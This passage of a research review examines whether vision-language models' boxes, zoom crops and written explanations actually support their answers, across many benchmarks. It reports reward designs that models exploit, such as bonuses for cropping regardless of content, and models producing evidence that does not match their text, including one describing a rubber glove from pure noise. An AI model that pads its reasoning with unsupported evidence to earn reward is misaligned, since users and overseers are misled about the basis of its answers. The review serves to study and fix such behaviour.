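A model may also use several small boxes where the reference has one large one. Fecso, Morano and colleagues (2026), in *A Visual Grounding Benchmark for Retinal OCT with Multimodal Large Language Models*, found this often in retinal scans. If three boxes each cover a third of a lesion, each has an IoU of 0.33 and fails, even though together they cover the lesion exactly. The researchers therefore compared the combined area of the boxes with the reference. Even so, the best of 27 general-purpose open models had an F1 of only 23.7% for locating signs of disease. On questions about whether a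 sign was present, such models reached up to 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Two tests from 2026 separate badly drawn boxes from wrong evidence more directly. In *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), models answered 1,897 questions about long PDF documents and drew a box around each passage, table or image they cited as support. Depending on the model, imprecise boxes accounted for 1% to 5% of failures, while citations of the wrong page or element accounted for 35% to 52%. Most of the rest were wrong answers. Documents have clearly separated paragraphs and tables, so boxes may be easier to draw there than around a half-hidden plate. Still, the result shows that pointing to the wrong evidence is a common error, separate from drawing boxes badly.

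The other test, described in *GroundSight at GroundLM 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), needs no boxes. A model answers a question and chooses the view of the scene that supports its answer. GPT-5.6 answered 91.5% of the 59 questions correctly but got both parts right on only 71.2%, which means that 12 of its 54 right answers came with the wrong view. GPT-5.6's consistency would be 75% by Wu and colleagues' formula. A system with extra verification steps got both parts right on 52 questions, and five of its seven failures were right answers with the wrong view.

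Finding the right object is hard when many similar ones are present. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, used crowded scenes where each target had an average of 48 others of its kind around it. Marking the target in the image instead of describing it in words raised accuracy on questions about its attributes by an average of about 15.5 percentage points.

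A model could also represent the right location internally and still write the wrong coordinates. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) compares the box a model writes with predictions made from its intermediate layers. A disagreement can signal a possible error without a reference box.

### Training on grounded steps

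Wu and colleagues also made 23,028 training examples that show the steps to an answer, with a box for each step. For the plate, the steps are to locate the man, then the woman beside him, then the plate, and then answer. They replaced an equal number of LLaVA's usual training examples with these and retrained the model.

| Model | Answers right | Boxes right | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
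| LLaVA-7B, answer first | 70.0% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| LLaVA-7B, trained on grounded steps | 74.5% | 63.3% | 58.1% |
| LLaVA-13B, answer first | 70.6% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| LLaVA-13B, trained on grounded steps | 76.4% | 67.1% | 61.8% |

The paper attributes the gain in consistency mainly to better visual understanding and describes the 13B model's box accuracy as nearly unchanged, but the table shows that box accuracy rose from 12.7% to 67.1%. Most of the gain in consistency must come from this increase, since answer accuracy rose by only about five points.

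The counts behind the 7B model's new scores support this reading. On attribute questions, the trained model answered correctly about 75% of the time when its box was right and 68% when its box was wrong, almost the same rates as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It had learned to mark the plate, but whether it answered correctly still had little to do with whether it had marked the right one. The training and test questions also came from the same procedure, which gives the trained model an advantage over the others.

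*Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes a box whenever it mentions an object. The system then inserts the visual features of the boxed region into the text before the model continues, so the next words can draw on what is inside the box. The 8B model reached a consistency of 67.7% on MM-GCoT, with 78.3% of answers and 74.2% of boxes right.

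Cheng and colleagues evidently used Wu and colleagues' formula for consistency, so their comparison with the earlier models is fair. They describe consistency as the share of predictions with both the answer and the box right, which would be a stricter measure. But on object questions they report a consistency of 66.1% and a box accuracy of only 65.7%, and the share with both right can't exceed the share with the box right.

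Training on grounded steps had mixed results in *VG-CoT* (2026). It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer accuracy from 48.7% to 62.5%, but the consistency between LLaVA-1.5-13B's reasoning and its answers fell from 66.9% to 65.6%.

### GRIT: learning to write boxes without reference boxes

Examples with a box for every step are expensive to make. Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, trained two small models to include boxes in their reasoning with only 20 questions, none of which had reference reasoning or reference boxes. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several outputs for each question and training favours those with a higher reward. The reward had three parts:

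- up to 1.5 points for format: 0.5 for each of two correctly marked stretches of reasoning, and 0.5 for at least one valid set of box coordinates;
- 0.5 points, on counting questions only, if the number of boxes matched the number of objects;
- 1 point if GPT-4o judged the answer correct, plus up to 0.1 for similar wording.

The reward does not depend on where a box is, so a box around a bare patch of wall gets the same 0.5 points as one around the right truck.

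The boxes improved anyway. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 72.9% of questions about spatial relations correctly, up from 49.5% when it answered directly. The average IoU of its boxes on those questions was 0.325, compared with 0.216 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same 20 training questions. On GQA, ordinary fine-tuning did about as well, with slightly better answers (64.6% against 62.8%) and slightly worse boxes (0.475 against 0.485). These IoU scores pool all the boxes in an output, as REX's grounding score does, so they can't detect a box attached to the wrong word.

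Fan and colleagues therefore added a measure of whether the boxes fit the text. For each chain of reasoning, a program draws the model's boxes on one copy of the image and the same number of random boxes on another. GPT-4o reads the reasoning with the coordinates hidden and picks the image that fits it better. The score is how often GPT-4o picks the model's boxes, so meaningless boxes would score about 50%. GRIT's models scored higher than models given ordinary fine-tuning or a single worked example in the prompt, but lower than 20 chains of reasoning written by people.

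This test is easy to pass because random boxes mostly land on walls, grass and parts of objects. If the text is about a woman holding a plate, a box around the wrong woman will usually match it better than a box around a curtain. The measure would detect wrong-object errors more reliably if the alternative boxes surrounded similar objects, much as the false sentences used to train the phrase-critic differed from true ones in a single detail.

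In one of GRIT's published examples, the model is asked how many zebras are in a photograph and first writes that there are six. It then lists seven boxes, the correct number, and adds that they are accurate and cover every zebra. The reward may have encouraged this mismatch, since it scores whether the number of boxes and the final answer are right but not whether the boxes agree with the sentence before them.

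Fan and colleagues also tested whether the boxes affect the text that follows. They deleted the boxes from the first part of 100 outputs and had the model continue. Its attention to the image was lower than with the boxes in place. This suggests that the boxes have some influence, but only tests that alter the visual evidence can show whether the answer depends on the marked region.

### Whether size helps newer models

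None of the leading models of 2026 has a published score on MM-GCoT, but several newer tests score answers and evidence together. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models on single document pages and counted a response as correct only if both the answer and the box passed. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used photographs and diagrams and required the exact outline of the evidence. The five best of the 14 systems tested used a separate program to draw the outline. Scores can be compared within a row but not between tests.

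| Test | Family | Score by size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues, photographs | Qwen2.5-VL | 3B: 47.2, 7B: 56.8, 72B: 39.0 |
| De Grandis and colleagues, single pages | Qwen2.5-VL | 3B: 0.9, 7B: 3.0, 32B: 9.1 |
| De Grandis and colleagues, single pages | Qwen3-VL | 2B: 4.3, 8B: 9.4, 32B: 25.4 |
| Ma and colleagues, long documents | Qwen3-VL | 8B: 7.5, 32B: 17.3, 235B: 22.5 |
| Nasr Azadani and colleagues, mixed images | Qwen3-VL | 4B: 43.3, 32B: 42.7 |

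Larger models did better in most of these tests. In all five model families that De Grandis and colleagues compared, every larger version did better than the smaller ones. Li and colleagues found the same for boxes alone in *GroundingME*. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 34.3% at 8B to 46.9% at 32B and 49.8% at 235B. Exceptions include Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 17.3 against the 122B version's 14.8 in Ma and colleagues' test.

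The tie in Nasr Azadani and colleagues' test is less of an exception than it looks. About 27% of their questions had no valid evidence to mark, and the 4B model did better on those. On the rest, the 32B model was slightly ahead (37.6 against 36.8). Their scoring is also lenient towards mismatches. With an answer score $S_a$ of 0 or 1 and a region score $S_m$ between 0 and 1, each question receives

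$$S=\sqrt{\max(S_a,0.1)\cdot\max(S_m,0.1)}$$

A right answer with a completely wrong region still scores $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32. The best system, which used GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, averaged only 45.5 out of 100.

So the claim that larger models do no better no longer holds as a general rule, although size alone does not guarantee a better score. De Grandis and colleagues trained three models of 7B and 8B on their own kind of data, and these scored between 33.4 and 37.0, well above the untrained 32B model's 25.4. In Ma and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same for their answers (85.9 and 86.1), but when the cited evidence also had to be right, Qwen scored 17.5 and Gemini 76.0. GPT-5.4 had the highest score for answers, 87.1, but scored 59.0 when the evidence counted too. Gemini's lead may be a little inflated, because Ma and colleagues used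 another Gemini model to collect the evidence for the questions.

Larger models seem to do better partly because they can handle two tasks at once. When De Grandis and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-2B only to mark the evidence, its boxes had an average F1 of 25.3. When it also had to answer the question, the average fell to about 8. The 32B version dropped only from 44.2 to about 40.

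## Zooming in while reasoning: cropped images that do not support the text

A small object in a large photograph may cover only a few of the patches that a vision-language model receives. Some models therefore crop and enlarge parts of the image while they reason, so the user sees text and crops in turn. If a user asks for the colour of a cart in a street scene, such a model might write that it needs a closer look, produce an enlarged crop and then answer "green". The crop looks like the evidence for the answer, but it may show a wall instead of the cart, or the model may have chosen "green" before it zoomed in.

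*DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) each trained a model of this kind with reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. DeepEyes chooses each crop by writing the coordinates of a box. Pixel-Reasoner does the same with photographs and can also select frames from a video.

### Altering the text and the crops

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues tested both models on $V^*$ Bench, which has 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in high-resolution photographs. They found right answers beside crops that were irrelevant or showed too little. To see what the answers depended on, they altered the models' reasoning in two ways:

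- GPT-4o planted one mistake in the text, such as a wrong colour, and repeated it wherever the detail came up. The crops stayed the same.
- A program shifted and resized the box of each crop until it hardly overlapped with the original (an IoU below 0.1, for example), and inserted the crop from the new location. The text stayed the same.

Let $A$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $T$ the text and $V$ the crops. With $do(\cdot)$ marking the altered part and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all questions, the textual effect (TE) and visual effect (VE) are

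$$TE=\mathbb{E}[A\mid do(T),V]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid T,V],\qquad VE=\mathbb{E}[A\mid do(V),T]-\mathbb{E}[A\mid T,V]$$

The results below cover only the questions on which a model zoomed in. The effects are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, nothing altered | Textual effect | Visual effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 89.00% | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 87.43% | −8.20 | −1.64 |

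For DeepEyes, this means 25 fewer right answers with altered text and two fewer with altered crops. The published p-value for the crops (0.69) is consistent with four right answers lost and two gained. Pixel-Reasoner got 15 fewer right answers with altered text and three fewer with altered crops. Neither model's drop with altered crops is statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect of altering the crops also stayed below one point on HR-Bench, a test with even larger images. Replacing the crops with random noise, or masking the relevant object inside them, made little difference either.

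So the answers hardly depended on what the crops showed. The models may still have used the photograph, since they had it in full and could read the detail there. If either the photograph or the crop is enough on its own, spoiling the crop changes nothing, just as removing the tennis racket changed nothing in Ky and colleagues' example. Many of the original crops were also irrelevant, so moving them removed little useful information.

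The comparison between text and crops is uneven too. GPT-4o's instructions required the planted mistake to match one of the wrong answer options, so the altered text practically stated a wrong answer, while the moved crop only failed to show the right one. A fairer comparison would have used a crop that suggested a wrong answer, such as a black cart when the right answer was green. Even with a wrong option written into its reasoning, DeepEyes answered 145 of the 191 questions correctly, presumably because it had access to the photograph.

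### Irrelevant and insufficient crops

Liu, Pan and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the crops directly. A crop is relevant if it supports everything in the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. It is sufficient if GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from the crop and its coordinates alone. If a model made several crops, GPT-4o judged them together. Some questions on $V^*$ Bench are about a single object, and others are about the relative position of two objects.

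| Model | Relevant: all | One object | Two objects | Sufficient: all | One object | Two objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 50.00% | 75.73% | 10.45% | 59.41% | 85.44% | 19.40% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 26.23% | 35.13% | 12.50% | 40.98% | 45.04% | 34.72% |

DeepEyes's crops covered only 0.74% of the photograph on average, and a crop that small will rarely contain two objects. Yet the model answered 86.84% of the questions about two objects correctly, so most of those correct answers came with a crop that did not support them.

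An insufficient crop can still be useful. For example, if the question is whether the woman in the red hat is to the left of the bus, a close-up of the hat doesn't answer it, but the model may need no other crop if the positions are obvious in the full photograph. A sufficient crop may also add nothing. *$R^2$* (2026) calls a crop necessary only if it makes clear a relevant detail that was hard to make out before. Relevance and sufficiency, like answer-grounding consistency, measure whether the visible evidence fits, not whether the model used it.

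On $V^*$ Bench, GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time. The annotators rated more of Pixel-Reasoner's crops as relevant (37.16%) than GPT-4o did, but they ranked the models in the same order.

### A reward for cropping, whatever the crop shows

Liu, Pan and colleagues blame the rewards used in training. The reward for a DeepEyes response $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau)=R_{\text{acc}}(\tau)+R_{\text{format}}(\tau)+\mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}}(\tau)>0]\,R_{\text{tool}}(\tau)$$

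The first two terms reward a right answer and the correct format. The last is a bonus for zooming in at least once, which the model gets only if its answer is right. Zheng and colleagues expected this condition to discourage unnecessary crops. But a right answer earns the same bonus whether the crop shows the cart or the wall behind it.

Pixel-Reasoner's bonus does not even require a right answer. If $p$ is the share of attempts at a question in which the model zooms in, and $H$ is a target for that share, each attempt with a zoom earns an amount proportional to

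$$\max(H-p,\,0)$$

If the target is 30% and the model zooms in only 10% of the time, the formula gives 0.2. The bonus disappears once the model reaches the target, and a separate penalty discourages too many zooms. Su and colleagues added the bonus because their model was initially poor at zooming and could answer many training questions without zooming. Under an ordinary reward, it stopped zooming before it had learned how.

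Models can end up zooming in automatically, even when it is unnecessary. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) reports that two models zoomed in 99% and 100% of the time on images where the whole picture was the relevant region. A small penalty for each zoom did not solve the problem, because it made the model stop zooming altogether.

### A reward for sufficient and small crops

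The remedy proposed in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* replaces the bonus for cropping with one that depends on the crops' content:

$$r=r_{\text{acc}}+r_{\text{format}}+\alpha\,r_s\,r_m,\qquad r_m=\frac{\bar I}{I}$$

The sufficiency term $r_s$ is 1 if another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The size term $r_m$ compares the amount of image data in the crops, $I$, with the average over all attempts at the same question, $\bar I$. If three attempts have sufficient crops with 200, 400 and 600 units of image data, the average is 400 and $r_m$ is 2, 1 and 0.67. With the weight $\alpha$ set to 0.5, as in the experiments, the bonuses are 1, 0.5 and 0.33. Because the two terms are multiplied, even a very small crop gets no bonus if the other model can't answer the question from it.

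Nobody has to draw reference boxes for this method. To test it, Liu, Pan and colleagues trained the same starting model with different rewards:

| Reward | Relevant crops | Sufficient crops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer and format only | 20.00% | 28.82% |
| Plus Pixel-Reasoner's bonus | 3.70% | 7.94% |
| Plus bonus for sufficient, small crops | 61.26% | 75.92% |

The second row supports their explanation, since a bonus for zooming in made the crops far worse. But the bonus is not the whole cause, because only a fifth of the crops were relevant without it, as the first row shows. When the reward does not depend on what the crops show, the model has little reason to choose relevant ones.

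The size term is also needed. Without it, the model learned to "crop" the entire photograph, usually twice.

Human annotators confirmed the improvement, rating 69.63% of the new model's crops as relevant and 71.73% as sufficient. Their ratings matter because the training had rewarded something very close to the sufficiency score. On the 4K version of HR-Bench, however, the new model did slightly worse than DeepEyes, with 37.50% of its crops relevant compared with 38.12%.

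The new model's answers also depended slightly more on its crops. Its visual effect on $V^*$ Bench was −3.66 points, or seven fewer right answers out of 174. The p-value of 0.016 implies that all seven changes were from right to wrong, so the effect is probably real. Still, three quarters of the crops were sufficient, and moving them rarely changed the answer. The training improved the evidence shown to readers more than it increased the model's reliance on that evidence.

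Better crops did not reliably lead to more correct answers. On the two-object questions, the new model and DeepEyes were equally accurate (86.84%), although the new model's crops were sufficient in 55.26% of cases and DeepEyes's in 19.40%. On the 4K images, the new model had more sufficient crops than Pixel-Reasoner (51.39% versus 41.55%), but when it zoomed in, it correctly answered a smaller share of the questions (72.35% versus 76.06%).

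### Newer models react to wrong crops

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, repeated the crop test on six models, but replaced each crop with a random part of the photograph as soon as the model requested it. Everything the model wrote afterwards could therefore respond to the wrong crop. When researchers instead keep the original text and swap only the crop, the text may still contain information from the original crop.

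| Model | Accuracy without zooming | With its own crops | With random crops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

The result for DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner holds under this stricter test. Thyme's stability is weak evidence, because the model zoomed in for only about one question in ten.

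The last three models, by contrast, often noted in their text that the crop did not show what they had requested. They then tried again, frequently until they ran out of attempts without giving an answer. When Wang and colleagues made them answer at that point, accuracy recovered to 36.6% for Mini-o3, 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, all below what the same models achieved without zooming. The loss of useful evidence therefore can't explain the whole drop, and the wrong crops must also have confused the models.

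For one question, Mini-o3 and DeepEyes had to identify what a glove was made of. Given a random crop, Mini-o3 wrote that it had apparently missed the glove, then tried another box. When DeepEyes received coloured noise instead of a crop, it described a blue glove with a smooth, pliable texture and answered "rubber".

Wang and colleagues measured what a single crop contributes by tracking the right option's lead, which is its probability minus that of the most likely wrong option. For DeepEyes, this lead grew by 0.412 after a real crop and by 0.359 after a random one, so most of the growth did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the lead grew by 0.200 after a real crop and by 0.001 after a random one, so the content of its crops did matter. But in 64% of cases, the lead was already above 0.95 when the model zoomed in.

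Two other 2026 papers also cast doubt on how much the crops contribute. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked two Qwen models through training and found that most of the improvement came from better answers without zooming. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) describes training in which models still wrote zoom requests but received no images. Their scores fell by at most about one percentage point on any benchmark. *Visual Thoughts* (2025), however, found that reasoning with intermediate images worked better than reasoning with written descriptions of them, especially on difficult tasks.

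All six models that Wang and colleagues tested have publicly available weights. Outsiders can't replace the crops mid-reasoning in closed models such as OpenAI's o3, so it is unknown whether those models behave like DeepEyes or like Qwen3-VL.

### Text that describes what the crop does not show

A wrong crop becomes a mismatch when the text beside it describes something the crop doesn't show. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this by replacing each model's first crop with either a crop of the object in question or a random crop without it. A judge model then checked whether the model's next lines correctly stated if the object was visible. For the last column, human annotators checked a sample of the models' own first crops.

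| Model | Object absent, text says visible | Object present, text says not visible | Own crops, text wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% | 45.8% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% | 2.9% |

DeepEyes has a lower error rate on its own crops because they usually contain the object, but when the object is missing, the text almost never mentions that.

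CodeV has the opposite problem. Its developers rewarded it for zooming into the right region, but its text usually says the object is not there. It then zooms again and often answers correctly. Rewarding the right region therefore does not make the text agree with the crop. The reward for sufficient and small crops does not ensure agreement either, since it does not depend on the sentence that follows the crop.

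DeepEyes stated or implied an answer before its first crop on 88.0% of questions, and 95.2% of those answers matched its final one. For the question about the cart, it wrote that the cart was green and chose that option before zooming in. Early answers can't explain the other models' errors, because Pixel-Reasoner gave one on only 21.8% of questions and CodeV on 8.2%.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training questions are more to blame than the reward. If a model can answer a question from the full photograph, it earns the reward even if it misreads the crop, and such questions become more common as the model improves. When they repeated DeepEyes's training, the model's accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Among crops that did not contain the object, the share in which the model reported seeing it rose from 51.7% to 100% over the same period.

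They trained FaithTwI, the last model in the table, mainly on questions where the right crop still helped. For each photograph $I$ and question $q$, they compared the current model's accuracy with and without a correct crop $V^+$ and kept the question if

$$\text{acc}(I,V^+,q)-\text{acc}(I,q)\ge\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a minimum gain. They also gave a bonus for correct answers without zooming on questions that the model could already answer that way.

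FaithTwI correctly reported whether the object was visible in 94.5% of the replaced crops. Without the selection of questions and the bonus, the figure was still 91.9%, so these account for little of the improvement. Leaving out 1,000 worked examples from the start of training made a much bigger difference. The model then reported seeing the object in 96.3% of the crops that did not contain it. Some of those examples show a model detecting that it has missed the object and trying again. Such examples are not enough on their own, however, because Su and colleagues had used similar ones for Pixel-Reasoner.

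The selection and the bonus improved the answers more, raising accuracy on the 8K images from 71.9% to 77.3%. The truthfulness of the text and the accuracy of the answers improved together, which they did not do in the earlier experiments with better crops.

### Images count for more in explanations than in answers

A model can also use the photograph more for its explanation than for its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, tested this on four open models with 7 billion parameters each. They used Shapley values, which estimate how much each piece of the input changes the probability of the next word, averaged over many combinations of the other pieces. If $\Phi_I$ is the total size of these contributions for the image and $\Phi_T$ the total for the text, the image's share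 is

$$\frac{\Phi_I}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}$$

Text contributed more than the image in every model and task, but the image contributed a significantly larger share when a model explained an answer than when it gave one. This difference was greater for reasoning written before the answer than for explanations written after it.

One plausible reason is that an explanation contains more words that depend on the picture. A model can guess "yes" from the question alone, but to add "because the man is holding a yellow umbrella" it needs some source for the umbrella. An explanation full of correct visual detail is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from the image.

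These models did not zoom in, so the result concerns whole photographs. The image's share also does not show whether a model read the image correctly. For example, the red fruit that led the bird system to describe a red beak would count as a contribution from the image.

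## Checking a written explanation against the image sentence by sentence

A description of a photograph can contain ten true sentences and one false one. Anyone who can see the photograph can check each sentence against it, but few people will do that for everything they read. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find the false sentence automatically, such as the phrase-critic for bird images.

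### Counting absent objects

An early measure that is still in use counts objects that a caption mentions but the photograph lacks. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, called it CHAIR, short for "Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance". It has one version for objects and one for sentences:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{sentences with an absent object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

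In one example, a model's caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the photograph shows no bench. One of the three objects it mentions is absent, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. Another model's caption mentions only the woman and the phone and scores 0 on both. The caption with the bench still scores higher (0.87 against 0.54) on CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with human captions. Training for a high CIDEr score could increase such errors. For one model, it raised the share of captions with an absent object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

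The 2018 models mentioned an object that was not in the image in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions on the standard test. The most common of these objects was a dining table, which often appeared after the word "sitting".

CHAIR covers only 80 types of object. A program maps words such as "player" to these types and checks them against the photograph's labels and human captions. Kettles aren't on the list, so CHAIR would miss an imaginary kettle. It would also miss a wrong colour, pose or relation. "The bench is on top of the woman" scores 0, the best possible score, if both are in the picture. CHAIR also needs a labelled photograph, so it can't check an explanation of a picture that a user has just taken.

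*Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR but applies it to long descriptions, and its second formula counts whole captions instead of sentences. This makes a longer text more likely to count as wrong, as with the bird sentences.

### Judging each sentence of a chain of thought

In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal and colleagues use judge models to check a chain of thought against an image without needing a list of objects. The models first write their own description of the image, then rate each sentence that describes it (perception) as faithful or unfaithful. They skip sentences that draw inferences (reasoning).

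One example in the paper asks which of two solutions contains more dissolved particles. The sentence "Solution A has 5 solute particles" is perception, and the judge can check it by counting. The conclusion that A is the right answer because it has more particles is reasoning. If the count is wrong, only the first sentence is marked wrong, so the label shows where the error began.

The best judge had a correlation of 0.69 with two human raters, who were authors of the paper, but the comparison used only the number of unfaithful sentences in each chain. If a person marked only the second sentence as unfaithful and the judge marked only the fourth, this counted as perfect agreement. The correlation therefore supports using the judge to estimate how common unfaithful sentences are, but provides little evidence that it finds the right ones. The correlation varied by subject, falling to 0.56 on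 school science questions. Asking the judge to justify its labels lowered the overall figure to 0.65.

Uppaal and colleagues used this judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, to test ThinkLite-VL, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They also tried a method for repairing its reasoning. The "false" columns show the share of perception sentences that the judge rated unfaithful.

| Test | False, original | False, repaired | Answers right, original | Answers right, repaired |
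| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |

The paper gives examples of right answers that follow false descriptions, but doesn't report how often this happens. Its overall figures do show that a model can write more false sentences than another and still answer more questions correctly. Of four models tested on MMVP, OpenVLThinker had the highest rate of both false sentences (11.8%) and right answers (50.7%), while MM-Eureka had the lowest rates (6.9% and 30.7%).

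ThinkLite-VL got almost two thirds of the MMVP answers wrong, even though the judge marked only 8.4% of its descriptive sentences as false. It may have drawn wrong inferences from accurate descriptions. But MMVP consists of visual patterns that are difficult for vision-language models, so the judge may also have missed some of the same details as the model.

### Rewriting the false sentences

The repair works as follows:

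1. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looks for the first perception sentence that misdescribes something relevant to the question.
2. ThinkLite-VL rewrites that sentence after another look at the image, with up to three attempts.
3. It then continues its reasoning from the new sentence, and the check starts again.

This keeps the true sentences before the error and replaces what followed from it. However, the paper's summary overstates how often it works. Of 5,532 flagged sentences, 2,096 (38%) passed after one attempt and 3,315 (60%) after three, whereas the summary says that one attempt corrected most false sentences and three corrected over 90%. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the model probably lacked the visual knowledge to correctly describe the details in the 2,217 sentences that still failed.

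The drop in false sentences is also partly circular, because one Claude model chose what to rewrite and another scored the result. The two agreed almost completely about which sentences were false (an F1 of 97.8). Answer accuracy, a more independent test, rose on all three benchmarks for ThinkLite-VL but fell from 50.7% to 47.7% on MMVP for OpenVLThinker. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B did the checking instead of Claude, ThinkLite-VL's false sentences on MMVP fell to 2.1%, but its accuracy also fell, from 35.0% to 32.0%.

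ThinkLite-VL could not do the checking itself. When asked to find its own false sentences, it had an F1 of only 30.8.

### How well judges find false sentences

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) compares judge models with human labels on a much larger scale. People marked about 104,000 model-written sentences as true or false of an image, and the judges scored each sentence from 0 to 100 without seeing the sentences around it. On average, Gemini 3 Pro gave a random true sentence a higher score than a random false one 79.8% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 77.9% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

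Better models make fewer errors, but those errors are harder to find. ShareGPT, an older model, made an error in 26.6% of its sentences, and GPT-5 in 6.5%. The highest judge score was 85.4% on ShareGPT's captions, 75.8% on GPT-5's and 62.2% on Gemini 3 Pro's.

False alarms are also a problem when errors are rare. A score of about 76% is roughly what a judge would get if it caught 70% of false sentences and wrongly flagged 30% of true ones. Among 1,000 sentences by GPT-5, 65 would be false, and the judge would catch about 46 of them. It would also flag about 280 true sentences, so only about one in seven flagged sentences would be false.

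Artificial errors are much easier. GPT-5-mini scored 94.6% on the FOIL captions, where researchers had swapped one noun, but 69.7% on captions by GPT-4o.

Saito and colleagues found several patterns in the judges' mistakes:

- They were weakest on wrong directions and wrong numbers.
- They gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether true or false. Opening sentences are often general overviews, which may simply look familiar to the models.
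- They were lenient towards their own captions. GPT-4o gave its own false sentences higher scores than false sentences by Llama 4.

A false sentence may also sound more natural than a true one. Llama 4 assigned false sentences a higher probability than true ones, even when the researchers paired them with a random picture. A judge that relied on plausibility would therefore tend to approve false sentences.

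Using two judges usually helped. On ShareGPT's captions, averaging the scores of Llama 4 and GPT-5-mini gave a result of 86.0%, compared with 81.5% for the better judge alone.

### Marking where a caption is wrong

A reader who sees a score of 30 out of 100 knows that something is wrong with a sentence, but not what it is. *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) asked models to explain the error in words and draw a box around the place in the image that reveals it. The test has 5,606 sentences about 2,569 images, some of which are generated pictures. The sentences come from Saito and colleagues' collection and average about 25 words.

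The explanations cover errors in actions, attributes, colours, locations, objects, quantities, states and sizes. A box passes if its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotators' box reaches the threshold.

| Model | Boxes right at 0.3 | Boxes right at 0.5 | Boxes right at 0.7 | Explanation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 34.1% | 17.4% | 6.5% | 70 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.5% | 14.7% | 4.2% | 70 |
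| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8% | 22.8% | 16.4% | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.1% | 12.1% | 9.1% | 54 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 23.5% | 15.8% | 9.4% | 52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 17.3% | 10.3% | 6.0% | 44 |
| Trained on GAVEL | 42.6% | 30.2% | 18.4% | 58 |

The last row shows a model that Gao and colleagues trained on about 35,000 sentences of the same kind. Before training, its scores were identical to Qwen3-VL-8B's. Training nearly tripled its box accuracy at the lowest threshold but raised its explanation score by only four points, so it improved much more at locating errors than at explaining them.

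GPT-5 often found roughly the right area, but its boxes rarely fit closely, and Qwen3-VL-30B did better at the stricter thresholds. Even at a threshold of 0.3, about two thirds of GPT-5's boxes failed. Most models' boxes were about the right size on average, which suggests that many were in the wrong place.

The explanation scores require careful interpretation, partly because GPT-5, one of the models tested, assigned them by comparing each explanation with a human one. Its instructions allowed ratings from 1 to 5, which a program multiplied by 20. The lowest possible score is therefore 20, and a score of 70 corresponds to a rating of 3.5, halfway between "partially" and "mostly" consistent with the human explanation.

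The test also includes sentences without errors. InternVL3.5-8B had the highest score on these (82) but was the worst at explaining errors, probably because it judged sentences to be correct too often. GPT-5, by contrast, scored 78 on object errors but only 58 on correct sentences.

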